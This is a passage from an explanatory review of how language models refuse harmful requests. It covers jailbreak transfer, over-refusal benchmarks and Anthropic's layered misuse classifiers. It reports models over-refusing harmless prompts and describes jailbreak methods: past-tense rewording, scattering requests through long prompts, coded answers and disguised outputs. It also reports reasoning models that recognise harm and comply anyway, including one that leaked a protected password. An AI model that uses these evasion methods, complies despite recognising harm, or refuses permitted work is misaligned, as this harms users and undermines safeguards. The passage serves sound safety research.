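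Other results from the study also fit the idea that recognizing harm is separate from refusing. The main axis of variation in the activations distinguished harmful inputs from harmless ones, and the next distinguished refusals from successful jailbreaks. Many jailbroken answers also warned that the activity was illegal or dangerous, although a model could add such warnings as a learned pattern without recognizing the harm.

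The shared direction may still be specific to image attacks. It helped against several kinds of them, but the defence doesn't apply to text-only jailbreaks. The five categories also don't include chemical, biological or cyber misuse, and LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small, old model.

In the second study, *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests. They call the resulting models "jailbroken", but they changed the models themselves instead of finding a prompt that got past their refusals. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to fewer than ten requests from a single category. They did this separately for six categories, including deception, security risks and violence, and tested the resulting models on 16 categories.

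The models complied in nearly all categories. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, their answers scored about 4.6 on average, and only slightly higher in the category used for training. The main exception was the model trained on privacy requests, whose compliance spread less to other categories. In the image study, however, the direction estimated from privacy violations worked about as well on other categories as the other directions did.

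The spread of compliance suggests a shared mechanism, but that mechanism may not be specific to safety. In related experiments with requests from mixed categories, models trained with the same method also became much more willing to answer questions about things that don't exist. Llama accepted 97 per cent of such questions, up from 16 per cent. The training may have taught the models to go along with almost any request, which would affect every harm category even if the models had a separate refusal mechanism for each.

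When asked, these models still rated harmful requests as policy violations almost as consistently as the original models did. Telling them to reflect on safety before answering reduced Qwen's harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 and Llama's from 5.0 to 2.7.

Models that Kabir and Tiganj instead trained to imitate harmful answers became much worse at judging whether requests were harmful. Safety reflection lowered Qwen's score only from 4.8 to 4.1, but it lowered Llama's from 4.9 to 2.5, a drop similar to the one after reinforcement learning. The researchers' description of these models as barely responsive to safety reflection therefore fits only Qwen. The poor judgements seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that further training leaves the internal harm signal intact. The two findings could both be correct if the signal remains but the model's answers no longer reflect it accurately.

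Restoring the original refusal direction did not repair the models trained by imitation and only partly repaired those trained by reinforcement learning. A model can therefore stop refusing on many subjects for reasons other than the loss of that direction. Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training from different random starting points, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

### Why similar models share weaknesses

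The internal workings of models also help explain why some jailbreaks transfer from one model to another. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (originally titled *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*), Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts.

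They measured the models' similarity using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then measured how much these sets overlapped between two models. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Jailbreaks sometimes transferred well between dissimilar models, but no highly similar pair showed poor transfer. The relationship was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

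Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The models became more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the trained model became more likely to work on the model it imitated. The researchers argue that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, as well as gaps in what safety training covered.

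This would make sense if recognition of harm depends on representations that form before safety training, as the work on OLMo suggests. Two models that represent text alike could then fail to recognise the same disguised request as harmful, even if different companies had trained them to refuse. But the study doesn't show whether the jailbreaks disrupted recognition or refusal. It also pooled requests on many subjects, so it provides little evidence on whether jailbreaks that transfer well between models can be adapted to new subjects.

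### Larger models and models that reason

All of these studies used open models, because the researchers needed access to the models' activations. Many of the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest had 72 billion. Arditi and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for larger models or leading commercial ones. Today's leading models have also had much more elaborate safety training than most of the models in these studies.

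Models that reason before answering may also refuse differently. Reblitz-Richardson studied, among other models, GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its refusals depended on a harm signal, but its reasoning could lead it to refuse or to comply. If that is common among reasoning models, the shared mechanism may partly be a process that happens as the model writes, and a single measurement taken before the answer begins would miss some of it.

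Some evidence suggests that parts of this account apply to larger systems. OpenAI uses activations to detect harmful content on GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that a leading model's activations contain information about harm, but not that recognition and refusal are separate in that model. A single refusal mechanism in each model could explain the failures of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but so could a disguise that worked on every subject. FAR.AI tested the models' answers and not their activations, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

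## Do models refuse because of the words or because of the meaning?

Outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models, but they can test whether refusals depend on words or meaning by changing a request's wording and its harm separately. Some test requests use alarming words but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, and others are harmful but contain no alarming words. A keyword filter would refuse the first kind and answer the second, while a perfect judge of meaning would do the opposite.

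Either half alone is easy to pass, by answering everything or refusing everything, so a simple score combines the two:

discrimination = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Youden's J is the share of harmful requests a system refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. It is 1 for a system that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a system that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random. A keyword filter would score −1 on a test made up only of harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests without them.

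### Alarming words without harm

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether models refuse because of the words, though both the test and the models it covered are now dated. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions made by editing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by turning a question about killing a computer process into one about killing a person.

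Meta's Llama 2, running with its original default instructions, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. Röttger and colleagues blamed this on "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. GPT-4 fully or partly refused only 8.4 per cent of the safe questions and refused all but one of the unsafe ones, which gives a discrimination score of about 0.91. A filter for single words couldn't have done this, because a safe question and its unsafe contrast usually share the alarming word. A filter for combinations of words might have, so GPT-4's result rules out only single-word matching.

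*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated prompts automatically to run the same kind of test on a much larger scale, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories and 32 models. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), its main result was that safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) has the most useful figures for newer models. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from public tests. Two AI judges from other companies read each answer, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only when both agreed that it was one. The table shows results on three sets of harmless prompts and on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, still provokes many refusals.

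| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

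The models wrote these refusals themselves. Opus 5 looks less cautious here than it is in use, because a classifier in front of it blocked another 34.6 per cent of the HarmBench requests and 17.4 per cent of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

All six models handle nearly all of XSTest correctly, but its questions have been public for three years and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem. On the two harder sets, the models still refuse many harmless prompts, and models that refuse more of the harmful requests generally refuse more of the harmless ones too.

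Most of these mistakes are consistent, so something about the prompts reliably triggers refusal. Jordan put the wrongly refused prompts to the same models four more times, and the models gave a mixture of refusals and answers to only 2 to 15 per cent of them. Counting borderline answers differently raises that share to as much as a third.

Over-refusal is much rarer on less provocative prompts. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports a rate of 0.23 per cent for that model in Anthropic's own tests. The refusals were mostly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic says Opus 5's rate is among the lowest of any recent model. A keyword filter would also make most of its mistakes close to prohibited subjects, but so would a careful human judge, because harmless and harmful requests are hardest to tell apart there.

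Another of Jordan's experiments suggests that a subject's vocabulary is not enough to cause a refusal. It used 265 cases, none from the clearly harmful sets, in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and sometimes complied. When Jordan rewrote these requests to ask only for an explanation of the same topic, 263 of the cases produced no refusals. If the rewriting had made no difference, only about 29 would have produced none. The models were therefore responding to what the user wanted as well as to the topic, although the cue could have been the phrases that ask for instructions.

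### Caution and discrimination

Tests that pair each harmful request with a harmless counterpart can help show whether a model gives fewer harmful answers because it tells the two apart better or because it is more cautious about everything.

For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experienced testers wrote 500 harmful prompts, all jailbreaks, and paired each with a benign prompt on the same topic. A panel of AI judges answered four to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful content of each response, and the average share of yeses became a risk score from 0 to 100. Among 26 models released between May 2024 and April 2025, those with lower risk scores usually refused more of the benign prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1, and refused 21.8 per cent of the benign prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 and refused 1.4 per cent.

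Results by domain are available for five models with public weights. Each cell gives the risk score and then the share of benign prompts refused.

| Model | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive | Political violence and terrorism | Criminal and financial activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 / 4.4% | 22.3 / 3.0% | 22.3 / 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.4 / 0.6% | 44.7 / 2.3% | 46.3 / 1.1% |
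| Mixtral 8x22B | 61.8 / 1.7% | 60.5 / 2.3% | 59.0 / 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.8 / 1.1% | 57.7 / 0.8% | 61.4 / 1.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.2 / 0.0% | 78.0 / 0.8% | 78.9 / 1.1% |

In every domain, the model with the lowest risk refused the most benign prompts, and DeepSeek R1, with the highest risk, refused very few. The models in between follow this pattern less closely. Mixtral had a higher risk score than Llama 3.1 70B in all three domains and refused at least as many benign prompts in each, so it was worse at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. Claude Opus 4, one of the newest models tested, combined fairly low risk with few wrong refusals. The trade-off is therefore not fixed, and models that distinguish the prompts better can reduce both errors.

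Each model's risk score varied by less than five points between domains, while different models' scores in the same domain differed by more than 50 points. This looks more like a general level of caution than a separate set of forbidden words for each subject. But the domains are broad, the test leaves out cyberattacks, and the over-refusal rates are based on few cases (DeepSeek R1 wrongly refused only three prompts). A finer breakdown showed differences, with biology particularly difficult for most models.

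The two prompts in a *FORTRESS* pair also differ in style, because only one is a jailbreak. Weidener and colleagues matched the wording more closely. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, asking for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. In May 2026 they ran every version five times on each of 19 models. All the tasks could be legitimate research, so refusing the riskiest version isn't always right. But a model whose refusals depend on the danger should refuse that version more often than the harmless one.

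The models' refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent, but a high rate did not mean that a model could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 refused the most. Since the three versions were equally common, it must have refused at least 85 per cent of the harmless ones, so its discrimination score can't have been above about 0.15. It also refused a separate set of plainly harmful prompts on every attempt, so it would have looked excellent on a test made up only of those. Grok 4.20 refused all of the plainly harmful prompts too, but it had the best discrimination score of any model, 0.79, and ranked seventh for overall refusals.

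The general vocabulary of the tasks does not easily explain the score of 0.79, because Weidener and colleagues checked that prompt lengths were similar and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level of risk. But the names of the proteins and organisms had to differ, and in their published example the riskiest version describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US government's term for tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. Grok may have used knowledge of which organisms are dangerous, or it may have reacted to labels like these. A filter with a good enough list of names could do the same.

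### Harm without the alarming words

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that models from 2024 were much more likely to comply with harmful requests reworded in the past tense, even when the information requested was the same. GPT-4o's compliance rose from 1 to 88 per cent with up to 20 attempts per request.

The differences between subjects partly support the comparison with keyword filters. On most models, the rewording worked almost every time for malware, fraud and economic harm, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on the last three subjects contain more conspicuous words, which often trigger a refusal however the request is phrased.

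Extra training to refuse reworded requests cut the success rate of the rewording on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 74 per cent to zero, tested on requests the model had not seen in training. But the model then refused 22 per cent of borderline harmless requests, up from 3 per cent. With a smaller share of refusals in the training data, it refused only 6 per cent of the harmless requests, but the rewording still worked on 24 per cent of the harmful ones. A model that already judged requests by their meaning shouldn't have needed this training. The rise in wrong refusals suggests that the model became more cautious in general, as well as learning to spot the harm.

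The researchers also suggest that a model may judge the reworded request to be more innocent. In that case, it is responding to what it takes the user's purpose to be, and its mistake is misjudging that purpose rather than reacting only to the wording.

Newer models are somewhat harder to fool with rewording. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) found that its reasoning model o3 resisted the same kind of rewording better than Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were fooled much more consistently. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) reports that GPT-5 family models also resisted a kind of rewording that often worked on GPT-4o, but that a different approach still got harmful answers to about half the requests. Developers may therefore have fixed particular weaknesses without making refusals robust to rewording in general.

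Those studies used wordings that were likely to succeed. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues measured the effect of wording itself. They fixed four alternative versions of each of 370 harmful requests in advance and sent each version once to five models from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, 5 to 13 per cent of the requests got a safe response in their original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other version. Random variation doesn't explain this, because repeating the original wording five times produced no new unsafe answers on the two models they checked.

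Rewording could make models refuse more as well as less. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the safe questions from *XSTest*, the models newly refused 6 to 18 per cent of them in at least one version. No single kind of rewording led to the most unsafe answers on every model. When the team compared each kind with the original wording on each model, only six of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in unsafe answers. In five of those six, the model gave fewer unsafe answers after the rewording.

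On average, the models refused 82 per cent of the requests in English and 75 per cent when the requests were translated into Chinese. A keyword filter with a list of English words would have missed the Chinese versions. The models may have learned Chinese cues as well as English ones, but the small drop is easier to explain if refusal depends largely on what the request means. Wording seems to matter mainly in borderline cases, where it can lead a model either to refuse or to comply.

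Models respond safely less often when they have to infer the harm in a request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gave models the same harmful requests in two forms, either stated outright or left for the model to infer by combining pieces of information. On average, models responded safely to all of the explicit requests but only 52 to 60 per cent of the inferred ones. When a long stretch of other text surrounded the material, the rate fell to about 42 per cent for inferred requests but was still about 95 per cent for explicit ones.

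The models caught about half of the inferred requests. A filter for explicit harmful phrases should have caught almost none of them, and a perfect judge of meaning should have caught them all. Some failures may have happened because the models solved the puzzle without assessing the request they had pieced together.

### Noticing the harm and complying anyway

A keyword filter blocks any text in which it finds a match. If a model recognizes that a request is harmful and complies anyway, the failure must come after recognition, which can't happen with a keyword filter. Such failures are easier to see in models that write out their reasoning.

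Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this pattern in o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When a reworded request succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway. Many of its answers were less useful to an attacker than those of other models. OpenAI reports an even clearer case with Claude Opus 4, which had instructions to protect a harmless password. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the user's message as a trick and concluded that it should not reveal the password, but its answer then revealed it.

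*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) looked for the same gap in 100 answers from DeepSeek-R1. The tasks raised a conflict of values, and the model was told to leave that concern out. It resisted on 57 per cent of the tasks without this instruction and on none with it. Five other models then read its reasoning. In 83 cases the model mentioned the concern but set it aside as a condition of the task, and in the other 17 the concern did not appear. The model never objected before complying. The finding shows that a model can notice a concern without acting on it. It does not show how often this happens with weapons or malware, because the tasks were not necessarily requests for dangerous information.

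Other reasoning models produce justifications for complying. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, clearly recognized that a request was harmful but reasoned their way to fulfilling it. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such steps, has a category for reasoning that adopts a charitable view of the user's intent and treats it as permission to continue. The benchmark separates this from reasoning that actually weighs competing principles, which could still end in a refusal.

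A model's written reasoning affects its answer, though it is not a complete record of how the model reached it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that when they held a particular piece of reasoning fixed, the model's decision to refuse or comply varied much less. In models trained to imitate a larger one, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could completely determine whether the model refused. So even when a model reasons about a request, its decision can depend on the surface wording of its own reasoning.

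Alarming words in the request may also prompt the model to write that the request could be harmful, so reasoning traces alone can't show that the model recognizes harm from the request's meaning. They do show that recognition and refusal are separate steps, which agrees with the evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

Models also refuse some harmless questions that contain alarming words. One group of questions in *XSTest* used violent words in clearly safe settings, such as video games. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25, but Röttger and colleagues noted that it mostly recognised the safe setting, so it had not simply misread the questions. "Lexical overfitting" is a reasonable name for these refusals if the alarming word triggered them directly.

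### Where the comparison with a keyword filter holds

The comparison to a word filter fits some of the errors. Current models still refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous, and some still answer harmful requests that they would refuse if worded differently. Training a model to refuse one wording can also leave it vulnerable to others, much as adding a word to a filter's list doesn't block its synonyms.

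Models seem to respond to much of a request's meaning, but also to cues from its topic and phrasing. In 2023, GPT-4 could already give opposite responses to questions that shared an alarming word, and later models refused most harmful requests even in another language. Topic and phrasing matter most when the harm is ambiguous or the model has to infer it.

The comparison with a word filter is least useful for jailbreaks that work after the model has recognised the harm. Adding words to a filter can fix one that misses a request, but teaching a model to recognise more kinds of harm will not help much if it already recognises the harm and complies anyway. If the refusal mechanism is largely shared across subjects, these jailbreaks are also more likely to work on many subjects than those that prevent the model from recognising the harm.

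## Do filters outside the model close the gap?

Filters outside a model can stop most jailbreaks on the subjects they cover, even when the model would have complied. They don't change the model or its own refusals, which are still the main defence on subjects without a filter.

### From pattern matching to trained classifiers

A keyword filter fails on any wording that its author didn't foresee. In *Rapid Response*, an early test of better options, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared a more flexible form of pattern matching with a trained classifier. They doubted that anyone could build a defence that resisted every jailbreak, so they proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block others of the same kind.

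The team took six known types of jailbreak and gave each defence as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at many different harmful requests. For one defence, a language model used these examples to write regular expressions, which are character patterns that a program searches for in text. For another, the team further trained an existing safety classifier on the examples. The team then launched new attacks on GPT-4o and two small open models.

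After one example of each attack type, the regular expressions cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types more than 15-fold, and the classifier cut it more than 240-fold. On variants that were new to both defences, the classifier still cut the success rate more than 15-fold, while the regular expressions lost much more of their effect. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, so its gains did not come from blocking far more of everything.

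The harmful requests in the final tests differed from those in the examples, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise the form of the attacks. A filter that does this could stop a retargetable jailbreak on every subject. But the unseen variants were modifications of the six types in the training data, so the results don't show how well the classifier would handle a new type. The approach also depends on noticing successful jailbreaks soon after they happen.

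### A filter built from a written list

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, start from the content the developer wants to block. Anthropic had first tried training the model itself to resist successful attacks, but Sharma and colleagues found that the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. They then turned to separate classifiers.

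The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what the filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the allowed ones include explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

A helpful-only model uses the list to write thousands of requests and answers, both harmful and harmless. Automated tools then translate them, paraphrase them and put them into the forms of known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. The classifier therefore trains on the same content in many forms, which directly targets mismatched generalisation. The classifiers generally became more robust when the team used more kinds of variation.

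One classifier checks the request before the model answers. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high. In a check of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, about 1.2 per cent gave harmful information before the classifier stopped them.

The team also trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a private code with the model, whatever the message is about. Without this rule, a user could ask for an answer in a code that the output classifier couldn't read. This deliberate surface matching suits a filter with a narrow job, but it also blocks people playing with ciphers for fun.

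### How well it worked, and at what cost

In automated tests, the team used jailbreaks to try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical weapons. The jailbreaks used techniques and disguises that the team had left out of the classifiers' training data. The attempts succeeded 86 per cent of the time when the model's own refusals were the only defence, and less than 5 per cent of the time with the classifiers in place.

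Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) attacking an earlier prototype and found no universal jailbreak. Even when the team combined each participant's reports, the most successful person got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. The successful attacks did not include some well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unfiltered models.

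One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error. The system sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. A good classifier can therefore fail because of the software around it.

The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The bounty shows how robust a filter can be when its developer largely ignores how often it refuses legitimate users.

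The version in the automated tests was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. But the wrong refusals fell heavily on people asking about advanced chemistry. The classifiers blocked 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26 per cent of those in a much harder, graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while being equally robust, so the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry was probably part of the cause.

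### The 2026 version

The 2025 design's output classifier saw the answer without the request, so attackers could get the model to answer in a disguised form that looked innocent by itself. They could also get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through a longer, harmless-looking prompt. Both methods tended to make the model's answers worse, but by very different amounts, so an attacker could probably find one that did little damage.

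In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request. This made the filter harder to fool but increased the computation it needed by half. To reduce that, they added a simpler classifier that screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the better classifier. The simpler classifier can be overcautious because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

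The final version uses the model's own activations for the first check. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Scoring a request against the refusal direction works in much the same way, but training sets the probe's weights using examples labelled harmful or harmless. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger the check.

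When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the conversation too, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so a positive number means the content is more likely harmful than not. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, because the probe's strongly positive score outweighs the classifier's mildly negative one.

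The table compares the four designs. In it, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
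| Request and answer checked together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check added | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute, with the final version using about a fortieth as much as the design in the second row. Its refusal rate is 0.05 per cent, down from 0.38 per cent the year before. The redesign itself accounts for little of that fall, because the 2025 design in this comparison refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic.

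The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. If the final version were no harder to break than the 2025 design, and the attempts were independent, there would still be roughly a 15 per cent chance of finding so few weaknesses in it. Attackers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on the three newer designs combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the 2025 design. This is better evidence of improvement, but the questions and the payments to attackers also changed.

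People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and no jailbreak got even half-detailed answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

The probe provides some evidence about the model as well as the filter. The team tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, using the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe detected harmful exchanges almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so they worked better together than alone.

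Claude Sonnet 4's activations therefore contained information about harm even when the text was a jailbreak. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model's harm signal can stay strong while its refusal signal fails. But the probe could use the answer as well as the request, so it may have detected harm in what the model had already written. The result also doesn't show that the model uses this information when deciding whether to refuse, or that the same probe would detect harm in a request for malware.

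### Why filters are tied to particular subjects

The constitution for chemical weapons has a long list of content that the filter should treat as harmless. Much of it is harmless, such as gardening advice, but the list also includes hacking into computers, making counterfeit money and building a bomb. Anthropic trained the filter to let these harmful requests through and leave them to other safeguards.

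This narrow scope made the filter better at its own task. Its performance fell when the team removed examples of harm unrelated to chemistry from the training data. The filter also worked better when they built it from a model with no safety training than from one already trained to avoid harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest that general safety training teaches a model a different definition of harm, for example that all discussion of explosives is dangerous, which interferes with the finer distinctions the filter has to make.

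Developers can cover more subjects by writing more lists. The bounty's prototype covered four kinds of weapon, but the method isn't limited to weapons. Each new subject needs its own boundary between legitimate and harmful work, along with training examples and checks for over-refusal. Each also adds wrong refusals. Developers therefore have good reason to filter the subjects where misuse could kill many people and to rely on refusal training for most of the rest.

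AISI has found that the strength of safeguards also depends on whether a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, so refusal training may be the only safeguard left.

A filter on one subject can make a broad failure of refusal training look narrow. For a jailbreak to succeed, the model has to comply and the filters have to miss it:

chance of success = chance that the model complies × chance that the filters miss it when it does

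Suppose a tester tries the same jailbreak on two systems. Only System A has a filter, and it covers only biology.

| | Model complies | Filters miss it | Jailbreak succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, biology | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| System A, fraud | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| System B, biology | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| System B, fraud | 80% | 100% | 80% |

System A's refusal training failed equally badly on both subjects, while System B's worked well in biology. But an outsider who saw only the last column would think both systems had the same narrow weakness. If someone turned off System A's filter, or if its weights leaked, the jailbreak would work in biology 80 per cent of the time.

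A commercial system with excellent results in biology may be like either of these. Grok 4.5 is probably closer to System A, because its service blocked most plain biology requests before the model produced anything. Timm and colleagues note that companies usually add such defences to the models they host.

### How to test the model separately

The most direct test is to run the same attacks repeatedly, adding one layer of defence each time. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random tenth of the prompts from their bug bounty.

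| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers stopped about 96 per cent of those that remained. Refusal training stopped a similar share, 14 per cent, in the automated tests on chemical weapons, which used only jailbreaks that had worked on a helpful-only model.

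Most of the prompts failed even on the helpful-only model, which was willing to answer. The researchers think this was because participants had changed the questions so much while trying to get past the safeguards. Without the helpful-only model for comparison, a success rate of 14 per cent would seem to show that refusal training had stopped 86 per cent of the attacks.

These figures may not apply to current models. Both tests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's more recent test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that refusal training can now do much better. The participants also knew about the classifiers and designed their prompts to get past them. Someone attacking an unfiltered model would probably choose different methods and might succeed more often. A fair test of refusal training therefore needs new attacks designed for the unfiltered model as well as old ones replayed without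 the filters.

In Anthropic's comparison of its 2025 and 2026 designs, the 2025 design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the version that checked requests and answers together guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models hardly affected the results, because how hard a guarded system is to break depends mostly on the strength of its classifiers. If they are right, even thousands of hours of attacks on a guarded system will reveal little about how well the model inside it has learned to refuse.

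Outside testers usually can't turn off a company's filters, but they can record how each attempt fails. A block before the model writes anything suggests an input filter, and an answer that stops partway suggests an output filter. If the model explains in its own words why it won't help, the refusal probably came from its training. When testing for over-refusal, for example, Jordan counted blocks by Claude Opus 5's classifier separately from the model's own refusals.

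These records still leave a large gap, because they don't show how the model would have responded to the blocked attempts. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of 100 attempts, and the model refuses two of the ten that get through. If the model had received all 100, it could have refused anywhere from 2 to 92. The ten that got through are not a reliable guide to the other 90, because their harm was the hardest for the filter to detect.

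Testers can also try the same jailbreak on subjects that the company filters and subjects that it doesn't. If the jailbreak works on fraud, harassment and counterfeiting but fails on biology, where the service often blocks requests early, the filter is the likely reason. This evidence is suggestive at best, because companies may also concentrate their refusal training on the subjects they filter, so the model itself could be better at refusing there.

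More access would settle many of these questions. Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, including the research organisations METR and SecureBio, with "employee-like access" to its models. If that access includes models without their classifiers, the evaluators could repeat the layer-by-layer test on current systems. Publishing the results for each subject would show where refusal training works and where filters do most of the blocking.

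### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait at least six weeks before training its next model, to improve security and alignment, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This delay is separate from the pause on releases, which is the decision that concerns filters.

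If a classifier's miss rate stays at one harmful answer in a thousand, it can still become inadequate as the model becomes more capable, because the answer it misses is more useful to an attacker. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

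The pause also suggests that Anthropic relies heavily on its filters. If it believed its models' own refusals were enough to prevent serious misuse, it could have released the models with the classifiers it already had.

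## Can safety training be made to generalise further?

Filters can make up for weak refusals on the subjects they cover. On other subjects, and on any model with public weights, resistance to jailbreaks depends largely on how far the model's safety training generalises. Researchers trying to make it generalise further often speak of "deeper" alignment, where alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

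A refusal can be "deep" in three ways. It can last through the whole answer, so that the model can stop even after it has begun to help. It can depend on what a request means rather than its wording. And it can rest on reasons that the model can apply to cases unlike those in its training. A model's refusals may be deep in one way but not the others. For example, it might understand every request but be unable to stop once it has started to help with a harmful one, or it might stop halfway through any answer that contains an alarming word.

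### Refusals that last beyond the first words

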